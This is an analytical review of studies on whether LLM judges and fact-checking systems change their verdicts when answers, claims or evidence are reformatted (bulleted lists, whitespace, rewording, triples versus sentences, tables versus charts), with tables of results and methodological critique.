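| Comprehensive list | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

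GPT-4o reversed 39.4% of its verdicts after the list rewrite. In a separate test, changing the length of answers reversed 36.6%. The mean across all five features is 16.0%. The article's subtitle gives this mean as 28.6%, which is the figure for lists alone.

The comparison suggests that turning an answer into a list affects judges more than some wording changes do, such as changes in tone or jargon. It doesn't show how much formatting matters in general, because the method selects features that already seem to mislead judges.

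HUB-J's rates may also include some reversals that the rewrite did not cause, because it starts from pairs on which the judge agreed with people, and some of those agreements happened by chance. If a judge picks the option people preferred in 80% of runs on a certain pair, then repeating the unaltered pair after one of those runs would still reverse the verdict 20% of the time.

### Why GPT-4o looks neutral in one test and unstable in the other

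GPT-4o had a signed bias of only +0.10 in Soumik's test, but it reversed 39.4% of its verdicts in the HUB-J test. Both results can be right, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out in signed bias but add up in a reversal rate. If 20 verdicts in 100 moved towards the list version and 19 moved away from it, the reversal rate would be 39%, but the list version would gain only one win overall.

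Soumik's results by subject show some of this cancellation. GPT-4o's bias ran from −0.45 in creative writing to +0.40 on factual questions. Averaging the five figures without their signs gives 0.34 instead of 0.10. Part of the 0.34 is noise, since a judge choosing at random would average around 0.2 with 20 comparisons per subject.

The same contrast appears for length. When Soumik paired short answers with versions that added detail but no new facts, GPT-4o's signed bias towards the longer version was −0.04, close to neutral. HUB-J's length test reversed 36.6% of verdicts. Because the two tests' results differ in much the same way for length and lists, the difference between their measures probably explains much of the contrast.

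The rewrites also differ in that Soumik's Markdown and prose versions are meant to have the same content, whereas a "comprehensive" list may add some. If an answer about winter hiking mentions water, a map and a warm jacket, a model turning it into a comprehensive list may well add a torch and a first-aid kit. A judge that then changes its verdict may be responding to better advice. The list rewrite could also change verdicts partly by changing the answer's length, since the reversal rates for lists and length are similar, but that similarity alone is weak evidence.

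To test these explanations, an experimenter would need to rewrite answers as lists without adding content, changing the winning answer in some pairs and the losing answer in others. They would also need to run the judge on each pair in both orders and repeat the runs on the original pairs. They could then count separately how often the verdict switches to the answer rewritten as a list and how often it switches away from it.

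Signed bias matters most to a developer ranking models over thousands of comparisons, because it gives the same advantage to every answer in the favored format. Someone who relies on a single verdict has more reason to care about reversals, since a judge that is neutral on average can still get that case wrong.

### Blank lines, spaces and indentation

Changing only the white space avoids the problem of added content, because the words stay the same. Dev and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges on samples of about ten items from three benchmarks. On Persuade, the judges graded school essays from 1 to 6. On HarmBench and FORTRESS, they gave mostly yes-or-no verdicts on responses to harmful requests. FORTRESS focuses on national security and public safety.

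The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the expected label, averaged over the four judges. It assumes the researchers numbered their layout tests in the order they describe them.

| Change to the text | Persuade | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (duplicates) | 37.5 | 68.2 | 83.3 |
| Blank lines | 35.0 | 61.7 | 72.5 |
| Extra spaces within lines | 52.5 | 55.0 | 82.5 |
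| Indentation | 40.0 | 50.0 | 80.0 |
| Paraphrase | 60.0 | 71.7 | 57.5 |

On Persuade and HarmBench, scores were lower on all three layout tests than on the paraphrase test. Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting changes reduce reliability more than wording changes do, although the opposite is true on FORTRESS.

The scores don't support that conclusion well, because they measure whether the judge agrees with an expected label, not whether it repeats its own earlier verdict. Suppose the expected grade for an essay is 3 and a judge gives it a 4, both before and after someone indents the paragraphs. The judge fails the layout test even though the indentation didn't change its grade.

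On Persuade, judges matched the expected grade for only 37.5% of the duplicates (unchanged essays) and an average of 42.5% across the three layout tests, so there is no sign of an overall drop from layout there. The layout average is about 13 points below the duplicate score on HarmBench and 5 points below it on FORTRESS. Those gaps could reflect real format effects, but the samples are tiny, and the judges' scores on HarmBench duplicates ranged from 38.0% to 85.3%.

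Paraphrased essays scored 22.5 points higher than unchanged ones, which is hard to explain as a benefit of paraphrasing. This result suggests that noise or the test design can produce differences of this size.

The ranking on Persuade also depends on the choice of measure. Exact agreement treats a grade that is one point off the same as one that is three points off. Averaged over the four judges, the error was 0.95 points for paraphrases, 0.50 for extra spaces, 0.68 for indentation and 1.30 for blank lines. By this measure, only blank lines still look worse than paraphrasing. Comparing each verdict with the same judge's verdict on the original would test more directly whether layout changed anything.

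### When the worse answer has the better formatting

A judge's preference for formatting is clearly an error when it leads the judge to choose a worse answer. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this error using pairs of answers in which people had already chosen the better one. Gemini 2.0 Flash removed attractive formatting from the better answer and added it to the worse one, otherwise changing the content as little as possible. The researchers then counted how many of a judge's originally correct verdicts became wrong.

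Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 22.1% of these verdicts wrong after the change, its highest error rate across the benchmark's twelve biases. The rate was 13.7% for o4-mini, 17.6% for DeepSeek-R1 and 41.1% for the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. It ranged from 20.4% to 50.2% among seven reward models.

These rates leave out verdicts that went from wrong to right. Across all twelve biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 correct verdicts to wrong ones and 291 wrong verdicts to correct ones, so a large part of its instability was not a consistent pull towards the worse answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo's changes were much more one-sided, at 1,087 and 118 respectively. Zhou and colleagues don't break these counts down by bias, so the balance for formatting alone could differ.

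Their quality check may also have made the formatting test too easy. They rechecked the 500 altered pairs with Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept only the 304 on which it still preferred the answer people had chosen. This was meant to remove pairs whose real quality had changed. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had the strongest preference for Markdown in Soumik's test, so the check probably also removed pairs in which formatting alone had misled it. Other judges might have failed on many of the same pairs.

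### Newer judges

Soumik's experiments date from April to June 2025, and the judges Zhou and colleagues tested also date from 2025 or earlier. In July 2026, Ballı tested an even smaller change on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2. Each judge saw the same factual answer with and without a leading Markdown bullet and had to say which version was more faithful. The bullet has no bearing on faithfulness, so this question is closer to fact-checking than one about overall quality.

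The size of the preference depended on the length of the answer, and for one judge the direction did too. A judge's bias on short answers may therefore be a poor guide to its bias on paragraphs. The test presented the answers in a fixed order and did not let judges declare a tie, so it is hard to separate a preference for the bullet from a preference for a position.

Ballı discovered the dependence on length through a programming mistake. A five-token limit, meant for the judges' one-letter verdicts, also applied to a model writing test answers and cut them to a few words. The faulty data also produced a 32-point fall in one judge's accuracy on Turkish text, which persisted when Ballı increased the sample from 50 items to 500. Only reading the answers by hand revealed the problem.

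*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in October 2026, and they are among the newest judges with published bias tests. They hardly ever changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places, so position bias, at least, has become much weaker. None of the tests isolates layout or markup, so they don't show whether the preference for Markdown has weakened too.

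## Does a fact-checker's verdict change when a sentence is reworded or split into triples?

A fact-checker decides whether the evidence supports a claim, and changing the claim's tone or putting it in brackets doesn't change the evidence. A format preference is therefore harder to justify in a fact-checker than in a judge that prefers bulleted answers, which may only be following its instructions, since readers often find bullets easier to use. Researchers have tested rewording more carefully than triples, so the rewording results give an idea of how large a format effect must be to be noticeable.

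### Rewording scientific claims

Wu and colleagues tested 11 open models, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, on claims from scientific papers. Each claim comes with an image of a table or figure that supports it and an altered copy that refutes it. The same claims therefore appear equally often as supported and as refuted, and the correct verdict depends on the image.

An LLM rewrote each claim in five ways: correcting the grammar, improving the flow, matching the style of a conference, making the claim more convincing to reviewers, or making it more cautious. Two other versions added a single word to the original claim, either a hedge such as "roughly" or a flourish such as "noteworthy". Each model checked each version ten times, and the researchers took the share of runs that ended in "support" as the probability of that verdict.

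Accuracy mostly stayed the same across wordings. Gemma 4 31B had one of the clearest drops: it judged a claim correctly against both images for 61.0% of the original claims and 55.7% of the cautious ones. Steady accuracy means little for InternVL3-2B, the weakest model, because it accepted claims 81% of the time even when the image refuted them.

The probabilities changed more consistently. The table shows how much the probability of "support" changed, from the lowest to the highest of the 11 models.

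| Rewrite | Image supports the claim | Image refutes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious tone | +0.018 to +0.062 | +0.024 to +0.090 |
| One hedging word | +0.004 to +0.025 | +0.014 to +0.037 |
| More convincing | −0.065 to −0.004 | −0.024 to +0.010 |
| Corrected grammar | −0.011 to +0.014 | −0.013 to +0.026 |

With a refuting image, both kinds of hedging raised the probability significantly for every model. Accuracy barely changed because most probabilities were already close to 0 or 1, so a shift of 0.05 rarely changed the majority verdict. The effects on accuracy also partly cancel, since a more lenient verifier is right more often when the image supports the claim and wrong more often when it doesn't.

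Verdicts on individual claims changed more than overall accuracy did. Grammar corrections alone flipped between 2.9% and 12.3% of majority verdicts, depending on the model and the type of image, and cautious rewriting flipped between 4.2% and 16.1%. The averages across all models were about 8% and 11%. Wu and colleagues did not run the original claims a second time, so it is unknown how many verdicts would flip without any rewriting. If the rate for grammar corrections is a rough estimate of that baseline, a cautious tone adds only about three percentage points.

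### Is it a mistake to trust a cautious claim more?

"Approximately 46.6%" is a weaker claim than "46.6%", so a careful verifier should accept it at least as often. If the altered table gives 46.8%, the hedged claim is arguably still right, but if the table gives 64.6%, the verifier should reject the claim with or without the hedge.

Two of the largest shifts that Wu and colleagues describe are hard to explain by tone alone. In one, Qwen3-VL-8B never accepted a claim that there were more bacterial categories in clinical samples "than cultures by media", but accepted the cautious version nine times out of ten. The cautious version also repaired the garbled comparison, which may be why the model accepted it. In the other, a persuasive rewrite changed the claim that a model "excelled" at writing to say that it "attains peak performance", and the probability of support fell from 0.9 to 0. The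 new claim is stronger, and it is false if any other model in the figure scored higher.

The human check doesn't settle how often this happens. The annotators judged 81.8% of the rewrites consistent, but their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.25 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa tends to be low when one answer dominates, and a measure less sensitive to that problem gave 0.71. But individual annotators found a changed meaning in anywhere from 4.7% to 32.7% of the rewrites they read. Under their guidelines, "approximately 20% better" counted as a change from "20% better", but "arguably outperforms" counted as the same claim as "consistently outperforms", which is debatable.

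Wu and colleagues also used a rule to find rewrites that placed a hedge just before a number, a unit or a comparison. The rule flagged 26% of the cautious rewrites. Leaving these out hardly changed the average shift for Qwen3-VL-8B, which went from 0.062 to 0.055 with supporting images and from 0.045 to 0.044 with refuting ones.

People who read a sample of the remaining cautious rewrites still found a change of meaning in about 22% of their judgments, so the rule misses some changes. But the rewrites that the rule did catch moved the probability by only 0.080 and 0.046. If the missed changes had effects of that size, they would explain between a quarter and a third of the remaining shift. So I think this model probably responds to tone itself, though the effect is small.

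People also respond to tone. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) restated claims from FEVER and FEVEROUS in five tones, including emotional and authoritative ones, and collected 2,400 human judgments. Acceptance of false claims varied with tone (p = 0.038), but acceptance of true claims did not vary reliably. The researchers then trained models to be swayed by particular tones, so their model results are weak evidence of how ordinary verifiers behave.

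Their dataset also shows how hard it is to change only the tone. A second model checked every restatement and rejected about 8%, yet one sample restatement of "Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas" gives his birthplace only as Texas. That restatement would still be true if he had been born in Houston, but the original would not.

### Asking the opposite question

An experimenter can also keep the claim fixed and reverse the question. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 judges whether an answer was truthful and then whether it was not truthful. They did the same for toxicity, grammar and whether a response gave usable help with a prohibited goal. A consistent judge should answer yes to one question and no to the other. A judge answering at random would contradict itself half the time, and one that always gave the same answer would do so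 every time.

The average rate of contradiction ranged from 5.7% for GPT-5-mini to 66.3% for LLaMA 3.2 1B. Larger models generally contradicted themselves less often, with exceptions such as Qwen 2.5 14B, which did so on 70.9% of the toxicity items, compared with 5.7% for the 7B version. On truthfulness, which is closest to fact-checking, the rate was 5.6% for GPT-5 and 15.5% for LLaMA 3.3 70B.

Hwang and colleagues did not rerun identical prompts to measure how often verdicts change by chance. In the Meta tests of nine frontier models, rerunning identical prompts changed between 1.1% and 11.7% of verdicts. A change rate near 6% could therefore be mostly noise, but the rates for the smallest models are far too high for that.

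Misreading the answers can also cause errors, because "no" in reply to a negative question may reject the statement or agree with it. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) interpreted about 71,000 replies to negatively phrased questions in two ways, once from the yes or no and once from the sentence in the same reply. The two sets of judgments correlated at only 0.67, compared with 0.99 for plain questions. Hwang and colleagues had their judges reason before answering, which may reduce the problem, but some of the contradictions they reported could still be misread replies.

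### How a fact-checker splits a claim

A long answer usually contains both true and false statements, so a single verdict on all of it is not very informative. Many fact-checkers therefore use decomposition, which splits a text into small claims and checks them one by one:

1. A language model reads the text and lists its factual claims, leaving out opinions and advice.
2. It replaces words such as "she" or "the company" with names, so that each claim makes sense by itself.
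3. A search tool uses each claim as a query and returns passages of evidence.
4. A verifier compares the claim with the passages and labels it supported, contradicted or not covered.
5. A program combines the labels into a score or a single verdict.

Some systems split the evidence as well as the claim. Yuan and Vlachos (2023), in *Zero-Shot Fact-Checking with Semantic Triples and Knowledge Graphs*, extracted triples from both and compared each claim triple with each evidence triple. They then used a common rule to reach a verdict on the whole claim. If the evidence refutes any claim triple, the whole claim counts as refuted. If it refutes none but leaves at least one unverified, the verdict is "not enough information". The claim counts as supported only if every triple is supported.

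This rule makes a verifier stricter even if its judgment of each piece stays the same. Suppose a true claim has four pieces, and the verifier judges each one correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others. It will accept the whole claim only 81% of the time (0.95⁴). If one of the four pieces is false, it will reject the claim about 96% of the time, because it usually catches the false piece and sometimes wrongly rejects a true one. Splitting can therefore change verdicts even if the format itself has no effect.

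### France's population in three representations

Text can be split into plain triples, as in RefChecker, or triples with qualifiers, as in TriQua. VeriScore, a fact-checking tool from 2024, instead splits it into full sentences that keep dates and restrictions.

Liu and colleagues compare the three tools on the simple statement that France is located in Europe, followed by the claim about France's population. All three handle the simple statement without trouble. RefChecker splits the population claim into three triples, which separates the figure from its date and exclusion. If the search returns a larger total that includes the overseas departments, the figure looks false because its triple omits the exclusion that would explain the difference. Under the strict rule, one refuted triple means the whole claim is refuted, even if it is true.

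VeriScore avoids this by keeping the population claim in one sentence. But if only the year is wrong, the whole sentence fails. TriQua also gives the verifier the full statement, but has it mark the parts the evidence doesn't support, and then counts the base triple and each qualifier separately.

Suppose the year is the only error, and each verifier judges its pieces correctly:

| Tool | Pieces counted | Pieces supported | Score |
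|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 2 sentences | 1 | 50% |
| RefChecker | 4 triples | 3 | 75% |
| TriQua | 2 base triples and 2 qualifiers | 3 | 75% |

The same text with the same mistake scores 50% or 75% without any change in a model's verdicts. Any comparison of factuality scores between these tools includes such differences.

### Which representation tracks human scores best?

Early evidence favored triples. Hu, Ru and colleagues (2024), in *REFCHECKER*, compared whole responses, sentences, shorter phrases and triples, using seven verifiers, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They combined the verdicts on the pieces into one label per response. On average, phrases scored 1.5 points higher than whole responses, sentences 5 points higher, and triples 10 points higher. Hu and colleagues suggest that phrases did poorly partly because they overlapped. Triples may have had an advantage because the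 human annotators had labeled triples rather than phrases or sentences.

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer verifiers on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. People had already split the biographies into facts and checked them, so each biography had a human score equal to the share of its facts that were supported. The table shows how closely each tool's scores correlated with the human scores.

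| Verifier model | RefChecker (triples) | VeriScore (sentences) | TriQua (triples with qualifiers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.892 | 0.878 | 0.893 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.894 | 0.887 | 0.898 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.892 |
| GLM-5 | 0.905 | 0.891 | 0.905 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.855 | 0.888 | 0.908 |

Plain triples correlated better with the human scores than sentences did with four of the five models, but worse with GPT-OSS-120B. Most of the gaps are small. With 157 biographies, a correlation of 0.89 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.85 to 0.92. Since the tools scored the same biographies, the differences between them are somewhat more certain than that interval suggests, but a gap of 0.01 is still weak evidence. TriQua's clearest advantage was that its scores were closest to the human ones with all five models, off by about 8 percentage points on average.

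Part of that advantage comes from counting smaller units. When Liu and colleagues also scored TriQua's facts as wholes, so that one wrong qualifier failed the entire fact, the correlations fell by 0.007 to 0.023. That is about the size of the gap between plain triples and sentences for most of the models. The human scores count small facts, so it isn't surprising that a tool that also counts small units comes closer to them.

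### Checking the claim without splitting it

In their second experiment, Liu and colleagues removed the search step and used ClearFacts, a collection of 1,590 short claims that come with evidence. They also added a verifier that reads the whole claim at once. The scores below are F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 100.

| Verifier model | Undivided claim | RefChecker | VeriScore | TriQua |
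|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 86.2 | 81.1 | 83.6 | 85.9 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 87.6 | 81.5 | 82.5 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 86.2 | 78.4 | 82.3 | 82.7 |
| GLM-5 | 83.7 | 78.5 | 81.6 | 81.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 86.2 | 76.3 | 82.2 | 82.3 |

The undivided claim scored highest with every model, and plain triples scored lowest. Sentences beat plain triples on ClearFacts even with the four models that had done better with triples on biographies, which is a reason to doubt that either format is better in general. Biographies consist largely of simple facts about one person, which fit easily into triples, while some ClearFacts claims require combining several pieces of evidence.

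Splitting claims mostly made the verifier stricter, as expected from the combining rule. With Qwen3.5-122B, TriQua accepted 73.4% of supported claims, compared with 80.8% when claims were left whole. The two methods rejected almost the same share of unsupported claims, at 96.5% and 96.4%.

Liu and colleagues read 50 claims that the dataset labeled as supported and only TriQua had rejected. They thought 23 of the claims were flawed, for instance because they overstated the evidence, and that the undivided check had missed the flaws. In another 20 cases, TriQua was too strict about a reasonable paraphrase or inference. Only four errors came from the conversion into triples and qualifiers. The 23 flawed claims suggest that the undivided check's lead is partly due to wrong labels. However, the sample included only cases where the undivided check agreed with the dataset, so it can't show how often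 wrong labels favored TriQua.

A strong model seems to gain nothing from splitting short claims when it already has the evidence. ClearFacts doesn't test the main reason for splitting, which is that a long text needs several searches and the user wants to know which part is wrong.

### Why these comparisons don't isolate format

The tools in the tables above differ in several ways besides their use of sentences or triples, so the results don't isolate the effect of format. The clearest difference is in the content they extract. Liu and colleagues ran the three tools on 200 longer GPT-4 answers about subjects such as psychology and virology. RefChecker extracted 5,198 facts, VeriScore 10,686 and TriQua 10,032, so RefChecker left much more of the text unchecked or packed it into fewer pieces. An LLM judge rated 92.9% of RefChecker's triples faithful to the original text, compared with 97.0%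 of VeriScore's sentences and 98.5% of TriQua's facts. A second judge was stricter but ranked the tools in the same order.

On the biographies, the search query also changed with the claim's format. All the tools searched the same Wikipedia articles and took the ten best passages for each claim. For the French example, RefChecker would search for the population figure alone, TriQua would add the year and the exclusion, and VeriScore would use the full sentence, so the verifiers could have been reading different evidence.

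On ClearFacts, every tool gets the same evidence but uses its own verification prompt. The prompt for undivided claims includes worked examples that TriQua's prompt doesn't. The number of pieces per claim also differs, which matters under the strict rule.

Some systems convert triples to text before verifying them. Yuan and Vlachos, for example, joined the three parts of each triple into a near-sentence, such as "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii". They report a gain of about 2.5 points over the same kind of model without triples. The brackets and commas of triple notation can't have produced that gain, because the model never received them.

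### The same fact as a triple and as a sentence

Research on knowledge graphs comes closer to a test of format, because the facts start out as triples and don't need splitting. In *Bridging Structure and Semantics*, Cui (2026) trained BERT, a small and fairly old language model, to tell true triples from false ones. One version received only the triple, and the other also received a sentence that another model had generated from it. Adding the sentence raised accuracy from 85.3% to 91.5% on the first of four datasets, and by 1.8, 0.03 and 2.5 percentage points on the other three.

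Cui doesn't report how much accuracy varies between training runs, so the smaller gains may be due to chance. The result also depended on how Cui chose the sentences used to train the generator. With a different selection method, the version with sentences did worse than the triple alone on two of the four datasets.

Some of the generated sentences also stated different facts from the triples. For a triple about MC Hammer's nomination for a Grammy, the generator produced a sentence saying that he had earned a Grammy, and added a category and a ceremony. The classifier still gave the right answer. The generator was trained on Wikipedia sentences, so it could add information or errors that weren't in the triple. Cui's experiment therefore tests whether extra text helps a classifier, not whether a sentence and a triple receive the same verdict.

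*OMNIA* comes closest to a direct comparison. Mistral-7B judged 500 candidate facts from each of four knowledge graphs, once as triples and once as sentences. Half of the facts were true. The table shows F1 scores (0 to 1) when the model saw only the fact. In the other conditions, the researchers also converted the surrounding context, so those results don't isolate the effect of the claim's format.

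| Knowledge graph | Triples | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 (general facts) | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| CoDEx-M (general facts) | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| WN18RR (relations between words) | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Socio-Economic (economics and policy) | 0.58 | 0.59 |

The researchers expected sentences to do better than triples, because language models learn mostly from ordinary text. Of the four datasets, sentences did better on CoDEx-M, triples did better on two, and there was almost no difference on the other. The researchers attribute the WN18RR result to codes such as "pistacia.n.01", which are hard to turn into natural sentences.

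These scores are less informative than they look, because a model that always answers "true" gets an F1 of 0.67 when half the facts are true. Four of the eight scores are below that figure, and the highest is only 0.08 above it. A change in format could therefore raise or lower F1 by changing how often the model answers "true", without improving its ability to tell true facts from false ones. The researchers also don't report how many individual verdicts flipped.

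In the one flip they describe, Mistral-7B rejected a triple that listed the genus Pistacia as a member of the plant family Theophrastaceae, but accepted the sentence "A member of the Theophrastaceae is a pistachio tree". The claim is false either way, so this looks like an error caused by the rewrite. But the sentence also replaces the genus with a tree and drops the triple's codes, so the wording changed along with the format.

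Conversion errors would make such a comparison much worse. The simple prompt in *OMNIA* introduced errors into 8% of triples. The longer prompt introduced none, but the researchers tried it on only one knowledge graph, so other researchers would still have to check a sample of the conversions.

Fixed templates are a safer option for simple facts. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) used a small set of them to turn triples into short sentences. This made some of the phrasing awkward, but it ensured that the same triple always produced the same sentence, without the variation an LLM might introduce.

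A short search found no experiment that keeps the fact and the evidence the same, changes only whether the claim is written as a sentence or a triple, and repeats both versions to measure how much verdicts vary by chance. Such an experiment would not be difficult. It could start with claims that lose nothing as triples, such as "France is located in Europe", and use a template to write the sentences. To separate the effect of format from that of splitting, it could also test longer claims in three versions: the undivided sentence, several short sentences, and those short sentences as triples. Comparing the first two versions would show the effect of splitting, and comparing the last two would show the effect of format, provided that the verifier sees the same evidence, instructions and number of short claims in both split versions.

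## Does it matter whether the evidence is text, a table or a chart?

The verdict V(c, e) depends on the evidence as well as the claim, so replacing a table with a chart could change a fact-checker's verdict on the same sentence. Suppose the clinic's annual report gives patient numbers in a table one year and in a bar chart the next. The claim "In 2024 the clinic treated 120 patients" keeps its wording, which avoids the main problem with turning claims into triples, but the evidence can lose information instead. If the chart has no printed numbers, a reader may see that the bar is close to 120 but not that it is exactly 120, so "not enough evidence" would be a reasonable verdict.

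### The same results as a table and as a chart

In *Format Matters*, Ho, Wu and colleagues (2025) built two datasets in which a table and a chart show the same numbers. The first, SciTabAlign+, starts from tables in computer science papers. They dropped tables that a program could not plot reliably, for example because of empty cells or ambiguous units, and kept 70 tables with 162 claims. They plotted each table as colored bars, as patterned bars, as lines, and as a "swapped" chart in which methods and metrics trade places. If a claim mentioned "Table 4", they changed the reference to "Figure 4".

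The second dataset, ChartMimic+, is built from charts that come with the Python code that draws them. The researchers extracted the numbers from the code into tables. Four annotators corrected the tables and wrote one supported and one refuted claim for each, giving 152 claims about 76 charts.

Twelve open models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, judged the claims using the table as text, the chart as an image, or both. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and refuted claims. Random guessing scores about 50. The SciTabAlign+ chart scores are averages over the four chart types.

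| Model | SciTabAlign+: table | Chart | Both | ChartMimic+: table | Chart | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 86.3 | 68.5 | 88.0 | 92.1 | 90.1 | 94.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0 | 58.3 | 75.9 | 83.3 | 87.0 | 87.1 |
| InternVL3-38B | 82.4 | 62.5 | 88.8 | 90.1 | 86.2 | 94.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 70.4 | 55.7 | 70.2 | 90.4 | 80.0 | 82.7 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 68.8 | 52.5 | 59.8 | 71.5 | 67.6 | 78.9 |
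| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 56.7 | 33.4 | 37.1 | 61.4 | 33.3 | 42.8 |

Eleven of the twelve models did better with tables than with charts on each dataset. On SciTabAlign+, the gap for those eleven ranged from 9.3 to 23.3 points. The type of chart mattered much less: average scores across all models ranged from 50.4 for patterned bars to 53.0 for colored ones.

Adding the table to the chart helped every model, but adding the chart to the table had mixed effects. InternVL3-38B gained 6.4 points on SciTabAlign+, while LLaVA-v1.6-34B lost almost 20, even though it still had the table it had used successfully without the chart.

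### How much of the gap is due to the charts?

For the largest models, the gap nearly disappears on ChartMimic+. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 17.8 points lower with charts on SciTabAlign+ and 2.0 points lower on ChartMimic+. The annotators who wrote the ChartMimic+ claims could see the charts while writing. The SciTabAlign+ claims come from papers that presented their results as tables, and a program drew the charts afterwards. A difference of 0.3 points is easy to check in a table but hard to check by comparing two bars, so some of the gap may come from charts that are poorly suited to the claims.

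A small human test suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. One master's student judged 50 SciTabAlign+ claims from tables and scored 94.0, and another judged them from charts and scored 96.0. With only one person per format, the test could easily miss a gap of several points. But the second student would probably have scored lower if one claim in six had been impossible to judge from the charts.

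The gap also varies between runs. *Encoded but Not Routed* (Kumar, Ho and colleagues, 2026) retested three of the same models on SciTabAlign+. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the gap between tables and colored bars was 15.6 points both times. For the 7B version, it fell from 18.9 points in *Format Matters* to 4.6. The new table score appears to cover a larger set of claims, but that explains only a small part of the difference.

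Ho and colleagues also calculated the correlation between each model's results with tables and with charts. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, it ranged from 0.26 to 0.45 across the SciTabAlign+ chart types and was 0.81 on ChartMimic+. They don't report flip rates, but these figures allow a rough estimate. If a model answers "supported" about half the time in both formats, a correlation of r between its verdicts means a flip rate of (1 − r)/2. Changing the format would then have flipped about 28% to 37% of verdicts on SciTabAlign+ and 10% on ChartMimic+. These estimates include the noise floor, which Ho and colleagues did not measure.

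They conclude that models under 8 billion parameters show only weak correlation between the formats, and so generalize poorly from one to the other. Their figures mostly support this, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached a correlation of 0.66 on ChartMimic+, higher than InternVL3-14B. Low accuracy alone can also produce a weak correlation, because a model that guesses when it sees a chart gives verdicts unrelated to its verdicts on tables. In an extreme case, LLaVA-v1.6-34B scored 33.3 on the ChartMimic+ charts, which is exactly what a model gets by giving every claim the same verdict when half are true. That would also explain why its correlation there is undefined.

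### Newer tests, and tables shown as images

None of those twelve models is newer than 2025. *SciClaimEval* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, February 2026) tested 11 models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, on claims from papers in machine learning, language processing and medicine. On tables, o4-mini came close to the human baseline, but figures were difficult for every model. However, the figures were paired with different claims from the tables, and those claims may have been harder.

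*Format Matters* shows tables as text and charts as images, so it can't separate the effect of using a chart from the effect of using an image. *Texts or Images?* (Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues, 2025) compared text with images directly by showing the same tables in both forms to seven open models that accept images, using 1,600 questions. The six smaller models did better with text when the tables were large. The largest, Qwen-2-VL-72B, did not consistently do better with either form. On questions that required reasoning about a small table, it scored 67.1% with images and 60.7% with text, but when it had to look up a value in a large table, it scored 3.5 points higher with text.

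The same researchers also tested two models on a task close to fact-checking, judging whether statements about tables in the TabFact dataset are true or false. Pixtral 12B scored 75.7% with text and 74.2% with images. On HiTab, a set of open questions about more complex tables, it scored 59.7% with text and 40.8% with images. A true-or-false test understates reading problems because a model that can't read the table still guesses right about half the time. Guessing would only halve HiTab's 19-point gap, and the gap on TabFact was 1.5 points, so the TabFact tables were probably also easier to read.

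A shared task in November 2026 produced a similar result with newer systems (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task*). Fourteen teams checked claims against evidence that either supported them or contained a small alteration. Teams had to submit runs with images of the tables and could also use JSON, LaTeX or HTML. The organizers ranked teams on images because they expected the text formats to be easier, but systems did not clearly do better with text. This table gives pair accuracy, the share of claims that a system judged correctly against both versions of the evidence.

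| Team | Images | JSON |
|---|---|---|
| SciTrue | 98.1 | 98.4 |
| Black Socks | 90.0 | 88.7 |
| Pro²Crast | 86.8 | 83.6 |
| TakasuLab | 73.8 | 71.3 |

Ho and colleagues draw no firm conclusion, partly because most teams had designed their systems for images. The top three teams in this table also compared the two versions of the evidence, which a fact-checker can't normally do. TakasuLab judged each version separately and scored about 24 points below the leaders, but above every other team that did the same.

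The JSON files may also have been wrong. The researchers used GPT-5-nano to convert the dataset's tables to JSON. They checked 100 conversions and found 19 with major errors, where the content no longer matched the original, and 22 with minor ones. Only one of 100 images showed its table incorrectly. A system that misjudged a claim from JSON may therefore have read the file correctly.

I suspect charts themselves cause most of the gap in *Format Matters*, since turning a small table into an image seems to lower capable models' accuracy only slightly. To read a chart, a model has to match a color to a legend and estimate a height, whereas an image of a table still contains the numbers. But no experiment here compares all three forms (text table, table image and chart) with the same model and claims.

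### Tables with sentences in their cells

Tables can also vary in how much of their content is in ordinary sentences. *Same Content, Different Representations* (Zhang, Maekawa and Bhutani, 2025) studied this, but it tested how well systems find facts in a table to answer questions, not how they judge claims about it.

The researchers started with tables in which every attribute has its own column. GPT-4o chose some of the columns and wrote sentence templates for them, such as "The {category} item {product_name} costs {price}". People then lightly corrected the templates. A program filled in the values, put the sentences into a single text column and deleted the original columns. The researchers call the result a semi-structured table.

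| System | Structured | Semi-structured | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.4% | 41.9% | −3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 50.8% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 38.2% | 36.7% | −1.5 |
| LLM-NL2SQL | 69.1% | 38.7% | −30.5 |
| XiYan | 69.6% | 24.1% | −45.5 |

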